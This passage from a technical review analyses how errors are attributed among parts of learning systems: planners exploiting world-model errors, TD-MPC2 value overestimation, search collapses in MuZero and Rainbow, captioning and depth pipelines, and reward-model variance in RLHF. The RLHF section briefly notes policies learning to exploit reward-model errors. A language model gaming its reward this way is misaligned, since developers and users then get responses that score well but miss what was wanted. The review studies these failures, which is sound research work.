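With the check, CEM's final plan succeeded on 76 per cent of the Wall problems, up from 39 per cent without it, and the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 10 per cent. On Cube, success rose from 64 to 79 per cent. Planning took between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent longer. Estimating every action separately, as the earlier method ACID does, raised success on Wall only to 64 per cent, and penalising disagreement among five dynamics models raised it to 61 per cent.

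The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, where success rose from 0.56 to 0.94. The check brought no significant benefit where the adversarial rate was already low, and with JEPA-WM on PushT success dropped from 0.67 to 0.52. The check also helps less when the search runs longer. After 60 iterations on Wall, success with the check was 0.65, so a longer search apparently finds plans that pass the check but still fail.

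### Planner or model

Tian and colleagues traced the problem on Wall to the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half of an action's true effect on position. Adversarial plans exploit this error with actions that are too large.

They then repaired the model instead of the planner. Fine-tuning DINO-WM on positions corrected with the simulator raised CEM's success rate to 0.82 without the check, and fine-tuning it on positions corrected from the images raised the rate to 0.85. The same fine-tuning on the original labels reached only 0.42 on a set of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the corrected labels. The difference between 0.82 for the corrected model and 0.76 for the check is not statistically significant.

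A team that tried only the check would attribute a gain of 37 percentage points to the planner, and one that tried only the new labels would attribute a gain of 43 points to the model. These gains cannot simply add, because together they would raise success from 0.39 to 1.19. Tian and colleagues give no result for both repairs at once, but since success cannot exceed 1, the interaction is at most 1 − 0.76 − 0.82 + 0.39 = −0.19. This negative interaction may be due only to the ceiling on the score. If each repair multiplied the odds of success by a fixed factor, the two together would raise success to about 0.96.

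The case for blaming the model is good, since its error has a known source and correcting that source nearly removes the problem. But the model had the same error at iteration 11, when success was 17 points higher than at iteration 30. The 37 points are weaker evidence against the planner than they seem. CEM was already good at finding low predicted costs, and the check did not make it better at this but gave it a different cost to minimise. For an engineer, the choice between the repairs is mainly practical. The check works even if nobody knows what is wrong with the model, but it leaves the model wrong for every other use.

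*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated the model from the planner by holding the model fixed and changing where the plans came from. It used a world model of a four-legged robot in a maze, with a gradient planner. The distance between the state the robot reached and its current subgoal was 25.3 before optimisation, 23.0 after 10 steps, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted distance kept falling. The paper also compared the model's rankings of sets of eight plans with the real outcomes. The rank correlation was 0.41 for action sequences from the recordings, 0.28 for plans proposed by a network trained on the recordings, and −0.03 for plans from the gradient search.

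By this test, the same model can be useful or useless for judging plans, depending on which planner produced them. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the search had already selected its plans for low predicted cost, which leaves less variation to rank them by. But the model was also useful in full episodes. When Liu and colleagues replaced the long search with proposals, five small gradient adjustments and a final selection using the model, the success rate rose from 67.6 to 89.1 per cent without any change to the world model's weights.

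Agrawal and colleagues tried two changes to the model's training. They first added the gradient planner's own action sequences to the training data, with the simulator's outcomes for them. This ought to help if the planner fails because it visits unfamiliar states, yet success on Wall stayed at 80 per cent. They then trained the model on small perturbations of states and actions, chosen to increase its error as much as possible, and success rose to 96 per cent, against 82 for CEM with the original model. The second kind of training makes the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, so it seems to help by changing the planner's gradients as well as by improving the model's accuracy.

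Planning can also fail because plans are scored badly, even when the model and the search are not at fault. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced a learned model with the real simulator on sixteen robot-arm tasks. The planner looked five steps ahead and scored each plan by how close it came to a target. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41 per cent of the time when the target was twenty steps away, about the same as with the learned model (40 per cent). Distance is a poor guide over twenty steps because progress may require a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping. An oracle swap at that range would show that the model was not at fault, but it might lead the builders to blame the search instead of the score.

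### Replanning

The main objection is that robots rarely carry out a whole plan without revising it. A model-predictive controller keeps replanning, so it may recover from a bad plan.

With replanning on Wall, CEM did almost as well without the round-trip check as with it, solving 0.88 of the problems within two plans against 0.89. But the published replanning procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans begin to deteriorate, so the result doesn't show that feedback can make up for the worse plans from a 30-iteration search. The check still improved the first plan, raising its success rate from 0.54 to 0.66.

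On Cube, replanning raised CEM's success only from 0.64 to 0.70. Adding the check raised it to 0.81, so feedback had not corrected all the errors. On TwoRoom, replanning produced most of the improvement, raising success from 0.77 to 0.85, and the check added another 0.02.

Alrasheed and colleagues measured the effect of feedback more directly. Their planner either observed the real outcome after each step or continued from its own predictions. Feedback raised the success rate from 23 to 30 per cent with five-step rollouts, and from 36 to 52 per cent with thirty-step rollouts. Feedback corrects the state from which the next search starts but doesn't change the model or the score, so the next search can repeat the same mistake.

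Replanning can even make exploitation worse. Boney and colleagues point out that a replanning agent usually starts each search from the previous solution, so the optimiser runs many more iterations in total than it would for a single plan, and each one is another chance to exploit the model.

### Action sequences and policies

Even an agent that replans evaluates fixed sequences of actions inside the model. The imagined robot applies the same torques whatever state the model predicts. A policy responds to each predicted state, which makes its rollouts much less sensitive to model error.

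In *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues trained dynamics models of a cart balancing a pole, each for a different length of time, and compared their rollouts with the true trajectories. When the actions were fixed in advance, every model's predictions eventually drifted from the truth. When a policy chose each action in response to the simulated state, the predictions stayed close for all but the crudest model, which had trained for a single pass through the data.

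This is because a balancing policy corrects the model's errors as if they were real disturbances. Suppose the model adds an error of ε at each step. With fixed actions, an unstable pole might multiply the accumulated error by 1.1 per step, bringing it to over 1,100ε after 50 steps. If the policy's corrections reduce that factor to 0.8, the accumulated error never exceeds 5ε. The imagined pole and the real one both stay nearly upright, so they stay close to each other.

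Policies also give an optimiser less freedom. CEM can set each of its 25 actions on Wall to suit one starting state and one flaw in the model, whereas a policy has to apply the same rule in every state. This is only partial protection, because training can still steer a policy towards a model's errors, and a policy that did not stabilise the system would not shrink those errors. Wissmann and colleagues tested only the cart and pole, where keeping the pole upright is the task and also keeps the predictions accurate.

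## A planner paired with a value function trained for another policy

The planners that Tian and colleagues tested had no value function, so value errors could not affect their plans. TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots, plans only three steps ahead and relies on a learned value for everything after that, so its planner can choose bad actions even when it predicts every state correctly. Errors in the value are also hard to correct, because TD-MPC2 learns the value of one policy but controls the robot with another.

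### How TD-MPC2 acts and learns

TD-MPC2 learns a dynamics model, a reward model, a value function and a policy, along with an encoder that compresses each observation into the internal state on which the other parts work. To choose an action, an MPPI planner compares 512 sequences of three actions. The policy proposes 24 of them, and the planner draws the rest. It keeps the best 64 in each of six iterations, or eight for robots with many joints. Each sequence gets the score

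r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + γ³Q(s₃,π(s₃))

The last term estimates the reward the robot would get if its policy π took over after three steps. That never happens, because the agent replans at every step and the planner chooses those later actions too.

The planner also chooses the actions recorded in the replay buffer. After a recorded transition from *s* to *s'*, the critic's target is r + γQ(s',π(s')). This depends on the action the policy would take in *s'*, but the buffer shows only what followed the action the planner took there. Suppose the policy would lunge in *s'*, and the critic values the lunge at 80 when it is worth 30. Most of that error passes into the values of states that lead to *s'*. A model-free agent would lunge, fall over and lower the estimate. TD-MPC2's planner simulates the lunge, predicts the fall within three steps and picks a better action. The buffer then has no record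 of the fall that would correct the estimate, so the targets still use 80.

In *TD-M(PC)²*, Haotian Lin and colleagues call this policy mismatch. They illustrate it with a graph of six states and a planner that looks one step ahead. From the left-hand start, the planner always finds the ending worth 10, so it never visits the other ending, whose estimated value is too high. From the right-hand start, that uncorrected estimate leads it to the worse ending. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have gone to the overrated ending at once and discovered the mistake. A good planner can therefore slow value learning.

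### Overestimation on humanoid robots

To measure the error, Lin and colleagues let the policy control the robot without the planner for 100 episodes and averaged the discounted returns. They compared this average with the value network's estimate at the start of an episode, where errors are easiest to see because bootstrapping carries them back from later states. In the two humanoid tasks, a robot with dexterous hands has to run at 5 metres per second or walk up and down slopes.

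| Task | Number of controls | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, walking on slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

These are averages over three training runs. On the harder tasks, the estimates did not tend to get closer to the true values as training went on.

The percentages look extreme partly because the policy earns very little by itself. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tested TD-MPC2 on the same two humanoid tasks. On the running task, the policy alone scored 8 and the planner scored 136. An estimate 2,159 per cent above 8 would be about 181, only a third more than the planner's score. On the slopes, the same calculation gives 118, half of the planner's 237. This comparison is rough, because the two papers trained separate agents and only Lin and colleagues discounted the returns. But it suggests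 that a value can be far too high for the policy and still be plausible for the planner, which may help explain why TD-MPC2 works as well as it does.

Planning also gives some protection against value errors. In the bounds that Lin and colleagues use, with γ = 0.99, an error counts about a third as much for a three-step planner as for an agent that acts on its values directly.

### A bound on the gap

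Lin and colleagues argue that the mismatch feeds on itself. Write δₖ for the largest difference, over all states, between the planner's return and the policy's return after *k* rounds of training. Write εₖ for the value network's largest error. They prove that

δₖ ≤ 1/(1 − γ^H) × [2C + ε_p + (1 + γ^H)δₖ₋₁ + 2γ(1 + γ^(H−1))/(1 − γ) × εₖ₋₁]

H is the number of planned steps, and C and ε_p stand for the dynamics error and the planner's shortfall in the previous round, as in the bound of Sikchi and colleagues. A large gap or value error in one round thus allows a larger gap in the next.

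With γ = 0.99 and three planned steps, the bound multiplies the previous gap by 66 and the previous value error by about 13,200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once the value error passes 0.008. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, but still conclude from it that a relatively large gap is to be expected. An upper bound cannot establish that. They also prove that a gap in return forces the planner and the policy to behave differently in at least one state. This theorem gives a lower limit on that difference, but under the same assumptions a gap of 50 guarantees a difference of only 0.0025 in their action probabilities.

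The experiment with the planning horizon is more informative. When the agent planned one step ahead on the humanoid running task, its value error grew almost linearly over 2 million steps. When it planned three steps ahead, the error grew faster at first and then more slowly, and the agent eventually earned higher returns. This fits the theorem, in which the factor on the previous gap is 199 for one planned step and 66 for three, but the evidence comes from a single task.

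### Keeping the policy near the planner

The repair in *TD-M(PC)²* changes only how the policy learns. Ordinary TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions with a high Q, with a small bonus for unpredictability. The new version maximises the average of

Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

over the policy's own actions *a*. The buffer now also stores μ, the distribution from which the planner drew its action in *s*. Suppose μ has its centre at a torque of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An action of 0.5 is three standard deviations away, so log μ is 4.5 lower there than at the centre. This draws the policy towards actions that the planner might have taken. The critic's target then depends on actions whose outcomes the buffer is likely to contain. To leave early exploration free, the new term stays off until the Q-values pass a small threshold.

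The change takes fewer than ten lines of code, and it greatly reduced the overestimates on all four tasks. On a benchmark of 14 humanoid tasks, it more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return after 2 million steps, excluding one task with a different reward scale. On seven difficult Control Suite tasks, the average gain was slight. Returns clearly improved on three dog tasks but changed little on the humanoid tasks.

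Better values may explain only part of the gains, because a policy that resembles the planner also proposes better candidates to it. When Lin and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the planner without using Q, it did nearly as well on the two tasks they tried. Another way of constraining the policy also reduced overestimation, but it made training less stable and gave worse results, so lower overestimation was not enough by itself.

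Blame is hard to apportion here because the error appears in the value function, the planner causes it by controlling the data, and the successful repair changes the policy. An exact dynamics model would not have removed the mismatch.

### The same planner with two policies

BMPC, another agent built on TD-MPC2, also trains its policy to imitate the planner. Spieler and Behnke tested both agents with the planner and with the policy alone, using three training runs and ten test episodes per run.

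| Task | TD-MPC2, planner | TD-MPC2, policy alone | BMPC, planner | BMPC, policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 595 | 551 | 587 | 564 |
| Dog Run | 358 | 89 | 678 | 670 |
| Humanoid Walk | 899 | 142 | 917 | 930 |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 136 | 8 | 139 | 91 |

Removing the planner on Dog Run lowers TD-MPC2's score by 269 points but BMPC's by only 8, although both agents plan with MPPI. This test would make the planner look indispensable in TD-MPC2 and nearly useless in BMPC.

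Even the ranking of two planners can depend on the agent that uses them. Spieler and Behnke's planner takes five proposals from the policy and improves each with a single gradient step, so it stays close to the policy and needs a good one. Replacing MPPI with this planner lowered TD-MPC2's average on eight Control Suite tasks from 657 to 433. It raised BMPC's average from 711 to 725, though that gain could easily be noise.

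### Values on another agent's episodes

BMPC also made it possible to check how TD-MPC2's value networks judge good behaviour. Spieler and Behnke recorded Dog Run episodes from BMPC's much stronger policy and compared three sets of value networks with the returns:

- BMPC's own networks were slightly too high overall and quite accurate on the best episodes.
- The networks of a TD-MPC2 agent trained with its planner were too low, but fairly accurate on episodes with low returns.
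- The networks of a TD-MPC2 agent trained without planning were far too low and gave nearly the same value to every episode.

The agent trained without planning had small value errors when it followed its own policy, so its value function would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. The value function failed only on episodes from a better runner, which its training had probably never covered.

Some of this apparent failure may be accurate prediction, though. TD-MPC2's value function is meant to predict the returns of TD-MPC2's policy. If a dog in mid-gallop would earn 60 under BMPC but trip and earn 15 under TD-MPC2's policy, then 15 is the correct value, even though the comparison treats it as 45 too low. Even a nearly constant output could be right if TD-MPC2's policy would trip from almost any state. A cleaner test would start that policy from states in the BMPC episodes and measure its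 returns. The distinction matters less for planning, because a value function that rates all these states alike gives a planner no basis for choosing a gallop over a stumble.

Lin and colleagues found TD-MPC2's values far too high, and here they were too low. Much of the difference comes from which policy's returns each comparison used. Suppose the network outputs 40 for a state from which TD-MPC2's policy gets a return of 10 and BMPC's gets 70. The output is 30 too high for TD-MPC2's policy and 30 too low for BMPC's.

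Selection probably contributes as well. TD-MPC2's policy learns to pick actions with a high Q, so it tends to pick actions that the network overrates. BMPC's policy learned without TD-MPC2's networks, so its actions don't have this bias. A network whose training data contained few fast runs will tend to give them the lower values typical of slower ones.

When Spieler and Behnke followed Lin and colleagues' procedure on Dog Run, TD-MPC2's values were too high early in training and too low at the end, which neither explanation covers. Lin and colleagues had tested trotting rather than running, so the studies don't contradict each other on any one task. But a steady upward bias can't be the full explanation, and Spieler and Behnke call for more research on the cause.

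One precaution is to make the planner avoid states where TD-MPC2's five value networks disagree. Spieler and Behnke tried this by adding a penalty at test time. The penalty was the product of a small constant, the mean of the five values and their standard deviation. The Control Suite average barely changed, from 657 to 652, but the average on eight humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of that drop came from one task, reaching a point with the hand, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. This may be because returns on this task are far larger than on the others, and multiplying all the values by ten multiplies the penalty by a hundred.

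### The true simulator with frozen values

A more direct test would be a frozen swap that gives a finished agent the true simulator to plan with. There is little evidence of this kind. Of the two closest studies, from 2020 and 2021, one made this replacement, and the other added a simulator and a search to an agent that had neither. Neither study tested TD-MPC2.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) made the replacement in MuZero in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. MuZero chooses actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one state at a time; each addition is called a simulation. Its policy learns to imitate the search, and its value function learns from returns earned while the search chooses the actions, so the mismatch between planner and value function should be smaller than in TD-MPC2.

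Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents search with the simulator in seven environments, including three control tasks, two Atari games and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With 25, 125 or 625 simulations per move, searching with the simulator raised the median score by only about 2 percentage points over ordinary MuZero. With the learned model, 625 simulations lowered the score by 4.7 points. The benefit of exact dynamics therefore depends on how long the agent searches.

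There was little to gain in most of these environments. Ordinary MuZero scored only 7.4 points more than its policy did without search. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled with the simulator and 625 simulations. But the simulator contains information that the agent cannot observe, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible, so better prediction may not explain the whole gain.

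The result was very different when Hamrick and colleagues also changed the planner. Breadth-first search tries every action, however unlikely under the policy, and takes the one with the highest value. With this planner, performance collapsed after any amount of search, even in the true simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each action once and see exactly where it leads, yet the agent did much worse than the policy alone. The value function was the only learned part still in use, so the errors had to come from there. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that values are least accurate after actions that the policy rarely takes. (Breadth-first search also keeps the highest value it finds where tree search takes an average, so neglect of the policy may not explain the whole collapse.)

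Tree search avoids most of these values. It ranks actions by their average value plus a bonus proportional to the policy's probability for them. After 50 simulations, an untried action with a probability of 1 per cent has a bonus of about 0.09, where values run from 0 to 1. The search will usually ignore that action, and an error in its value then does no harm. TD-MPC2 is less protected because most of its candidates do not come from its policy. An exact simulator might therefore expose more of its value errors.

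The protection has limits even in MuZero. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a small number of Pac-Man mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, scores began to fall after 125 simulations. With the simulator, scores kept rising for longer but had begun to fall by 3,125 simulations. Errors in the dynamics cannot explain the decline with the simulator, so a longer search can also exploit errors in the value function.

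Hallak, Dalal and colleagues saw a similar collapse in *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021) with Rainbow, a model-free agent that plays Atari games by taking the action with the highest Q. They left its trained network unchanged and added an exact emulator and a search through every action sequence up to a fixed depth. In many games the score fell, sometimes to the level of random play, and it fell especially sharply when the search looked only one step ahead.

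In one Breakout position, the ball is falling and the paddle should move left. From the current position, the network gives "left" the highest value. After one emulated step, it gives the position that follows "left" the lowest value. That low value is correct because the agent is about to lose, but the network overrates the positions after the other actions, which were rare in training. The search therefore moves the paddle right. The one-step search agreed with the original policy in only 18 per cent of states in Breakout and 2 per cent in Frostbite.

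Hallak and colleagues explain this with the optimizer's curse. They assume that the estimates are right on average, but noisier after a first action that the policy would not take. Suppose there are four actions and the search looks three steps ahead. The policy's own first action leads to 16 final states, and the other three lead to 48. If all these states are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 after the policy's action and 2 after the others, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.8 on average in the first group and 4.5 in the second. The policy's action then has to be truly better by about 2.7 for the two groups' highest estimates to match on average.

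Their correction estimates this difference from the network's errors and subtracts it from the score of every action that the policy would not have taken. With the correction, scores rose as the search went deeper, and in several games they were more than double the original agent's. These runs used the same emulator and value network as the runs that collapsed, and differed only in the rule for comparing actions.

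## Improved parts in perception pipelines and reward models

Most of the failures so far involved a planner or policy that favored actions with overestimated values. An improved part can also worsen a system that only describes photographs, even though such a system doesn't search for high values and its outputs don't affect its next input.

### Human corrections to a captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that writes one-sentence captions. Each photograph passes through three components, which the system's builders had trained separately:

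1. The visual detector lists words that may apply to the photograph, from a vocabulary of 1,000, and gives each a score.
2. The language model turns the list into the 500 likeliest captions. It has no access to the photograph.
3. The reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks the best match.

Nobody has an exact version of any of these components, so Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct their outputs for 1,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a standard captioning dataset. Workers corrected the detector by adding and removing objects and activities. They corrected the language model by marking ungrammatical or absurd captions, which the system dropped. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The system then continued from the corrected output with its other components unchanged, so these are frozen swaps.

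Workers also rated the final captions from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of its ratings were 4 or 5. CIDEr scores a caption automatically by comparing it with five captions written by people.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.8% | 0.974 |
| visual detector | 68.0% | 1.045 |
| language model | 59.3% | 0.980 |
| reranker | 73.6% | 1.087 |
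| all three | 86.9% | 1.106 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. But the reranker had an advantage in this test because it comes last, and the workers who replaced it picked the captions that people liked, which is nearly what the final rating measures. Their choices could therefore make up for mistakes by the other two components.

Blame looks almost additive when measured by the ratings. The separate corrections add 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, and all three together add 29.1, which is a small positive interaction. The same corrections to the same photographs have a large negative interaction on CIDEr, where the separate gains sum to 0.190 but the joint gain is only 0.132.

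The ratings may also be nearly additive because opposing interactions cancel. Correcting the reranker is useless when all ten captions are bad, and only 80.8 per cent of the photographs had a satisfactory caption among the ten. The full set of corrections exceeded that limit because correcting the earlier components produced better captions, which is a positive interaction. But correcting the detector and correcting the reranker both remove captions that mention objects missing from the photograph, so their gains partly overlap. Separating these effects would require results for pairs of corrected components, which Nushi and colleagues do not report.

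One photograph shows a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector's list wrongly included "computer", and deleting that word made the caption worse. The wrong word had been masking a weakness in the language model, which gives a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses. Given the corrected list, the model produced a caption about a person.

When workers corrected only the activities, the captions may also have become slightly worse across the whole sample. The share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent, and one corrected list led to the caption "A woman holding an office". Correcting only the objects raised the share to 69.1 per cent, but correcting both objects and activities raised it only to 68.0. Each of these two drops amounts to about ten photographs, so they could be noise in the ratings, though CIDEr also fell in both cases.

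Some corrections also slightly lowered the ratings of photographs whose captions were satisfactory at the start. Part of that decline is probably regression to the mean, since those photographs were selected for their high first ratings.

### Harm that remains after retraining

The captioning system's language model had no chance to adapt to better word lists. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked whether an improvement can still do harm when the rest of the system does adapt. They call the model that supplies an output "upstream" and the model that uses it "downstream". A self-defeating improvement makes the upstream model better on its own test but makes a downstream model worse, even after that model is retrained on the new output.

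To explain how this can happen, they compare the trained downstream model, *w*, with three better ones. Write w* for the best possible model of the task, w† for the best possible model that sees only the upstream output, and w_H for the best model of the type the engineers have chosen, such as a linear classifier. With L for the average loss,

L(w) − L(w*) = [L(w†) − L(w*)] + [L(w_H) − L(w†)] + [L(w) − L(w_H)]

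The three brackets are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. They always sum to the total because the intermediate losses cancel. But they do not give each component a fixed amount of blame, since a new upstream model can change all three:

- The upstream error rises if the new output omits something the downstream task needs. An image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs the same representation, and no classifier could then recover the breed.
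- The approximation error rises if the information is there but the downstream model cannot use it. For example, more accurate positions may separate two classes along a curve when the downstream model can only draw straight lines.
- The estimation error rises if the right downstream model becomes harder to find from the available examples. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has only six.

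Retraining cannot restore lost information, change the type of model or supply more examples, so any of these errors can survive it.

When a system has two upstream models, improving one can also make it work less well with the other. Suppose two pedestrian detectors never miss a pedestrian but sometimes raise false alarms. One reacts to statues, which appear in 10 per cent of images, and the other to signposts, which appear in a different 20 per cent. A downstream model that reports a pedestrian only when both detectors do is always right. If engineers replace the signpost-prone detector with one that reacts to statues instead, the detector's accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent, but the system's accuracy falls from 100 to 90 per cent because both detectors now make the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues call the added loss upstream compatibility error.

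### Depth estimates for cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues looked for self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. Two cameras sit side by side, and an upstream model estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far that point shifts between the two images. A fixed formula converts the disparities into a 3D point cloud, and downstream models find cars and pedestrians in it.

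Depth is a constant C divided by disparity, so a small disparity error of e at depth z becomes a depth error of about z²e/C. The same disparity error produces a depth error 16 times as large at 40 metres as at 10. The original upstream model was trained to reduce depth error, which puts most weight on distant points. Wu and colleagues trained a new version to reduce disparity error, which was also their test measure. On KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car, the new version's test error was 1.21, against 1.28 for the original.

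The detectors were trained separately for each version and for exact disparities. The scores below are 3D average precision; higher is better.

| Detector | Original disparities | Improved disparities | Exact disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

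Three of the four detectors did worse with the improved disparities, despite the retraining. The fourth also did worse when Wu and colleagues scored positions as seen from above, falling from 50.49 to 48.29. The tables give no spread across training runs, so the losses of about a point on cars are weaker evidence than the loss of nearly 7 points on pedestrians.

Here the perfect component helps a great deal and the slightly better one does harm, which is the reverse of the hopping robot's failure. Engineers who tried an oracle swap would correctly conclude that poor disparities were limiting the system, but they would have no warning that their next disparity model, with a lower test error, would make detection worse.

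For cars, the likely cause is a higher upstream error. With the new model, disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2 beyond that, and most cars are fairly far away. Whether the new model is better therefore depends on the measure, as with the objective mismatch that Lambert and colleagues found in dynamics models.

That explanation does not apply to pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the disparities had improved. Wu and colleagues suspected that the problem was the detector's training data, which included distant pedestrians whose points had become noisier. This noise could make it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like at any distance. When they removed pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the training data, the improved disparities raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and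 Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14.

Retraining thus removed the harm to pedestrian detection only when the training data changed too. Even then, Point-RCNN did no better than the 34.42 it had scored with the original disparities and all the pedestrians. Leaving out distant pedestrians lowered its score by about 4 points with the original disparities and raised it by more than 6 with the improved ones.

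### Reward models that separate responses too little

An exact reward can also be a poor replacement for a learned one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy is a language model, the state is a user's prompt, and the action is a complete response. There is no dynamics model or planner. A reward model, trained on people's comparisons of responses, scores each response, and the policy is then trained to make high-scoring responses more probable.

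Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train the policy very slowly.

The reason is easiest to see in a policy that stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response and converts these numbers into probabilities. During training,

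rate of change of a response's logit = its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose two responses are equally likely and have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the logits change at rates of 0.2 and −0.2. A reward model that scores the responses 0.501 and 0.499 ranks them in the same order, but the rates are then 0.0005 and −0.0005, so training starts out 400 times slower.

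The condition for slow training is therefore low reward variance, which for each prompt is

½ × average of [r(y) − r(y')]²

over pairs of responses *y* and *y'* that the policy would actually produce. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes the minimum time ten times longer. The proof has to exclude the possibility that the updates start small but grow quickly, and it does so by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well. The theorem covers language models in general, though it assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It gives only a lower limit on the time, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

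For the simple policy above, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model gives one good response a high score and all the others scores near zero, in almost any order, so the policy learns to produce the good response.

The problem here is a weak training signal. It doesn't require unfamiliar inputs, because the policy can produce the same responses as before. The reward model ranks all of them correctly, so there is no error for another component to mask or for a search to exploit. The closest parallel among the robot examples is actor expansion, where the simulator's predictions were exact but its gradients were hard to learn from.

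### Learned rewards against the true one

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward because human preferences are not available as a formula. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of training prompts that used the policy's own responses. They also made an artificial reward model by multiplying the true rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt but almost eliminates the signal on that half. Finally, they trained a policy on the true reward.

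They rescaled each reward to the same overall spread to make the variances comparable. The table leaves out two of the trained models, which fall between the ones shown.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses for all prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on them for half of the prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on none of them | 0.314 | 58.7% |
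| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

The shrunken reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one epoch, which here covered half of the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The negative correlation may not generalize, because it comes from six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They note that the relationship depends on which models are included. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

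Training on the unaltered true reward is the real oracle swap, and it is less contrived. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The rescaling helps explain why. It sets the total variance to 1, so a variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of the variation in true reward is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, which the policy cannot choose. For the first model in the table, the share between responses to the same prompt is 63 per cent.

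The learned reward's advantage can disappear with longer training. When a policy is trained on a learned reward model, its true reward levels off sooner than with the exact reward, and may then fall as the policy learns to exploit the model's errors. The swap-in effect of the exact reward can therefore be negative early in training and positive later.

Which reward model works best also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. Of the four, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain in true reward for one version of Llama-3.2-1B (0.320) and the smallest for another (0.097). How the agent uses the rewards matters too. If it just generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score, only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

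### Rescaling the rewards

In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the rewards to enlarge the differences between them did not change the trends. Training estimates its updates from a few sampled responses. When the differences between rewards are small, noise can dominate the estimate, and multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise along with the differences.

GRPO, a common training method, instead divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation. This would almost completely undo the artificial shrinkage, because multiplying a prompt's rewards by 0.001 also multiplies their standard deviation by 0.001. Razin and colleagues used GRPO with the public reward models but not with the shrunken one, so the shrunken model's poor result may apply only to methods that omit this division.

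Researchers disagree about how much the division helps. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so the prompts whose rewards vary least get the noisiest updates. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division acts as an adaptive step size, taking larger steps where the objective is smoother, and proves that it speeds up convergence under certain assumptions. Both can be right, since a larger step can speed up learning on one prompt and amplify noise on another. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) instead adjusts the rewards to increase their variance while preserving their average.

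### Mediocre responses

Apart from the effect of variance, an exact reward can also slow a policy's learning by giving fair credit to mediocre responses. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same research group.

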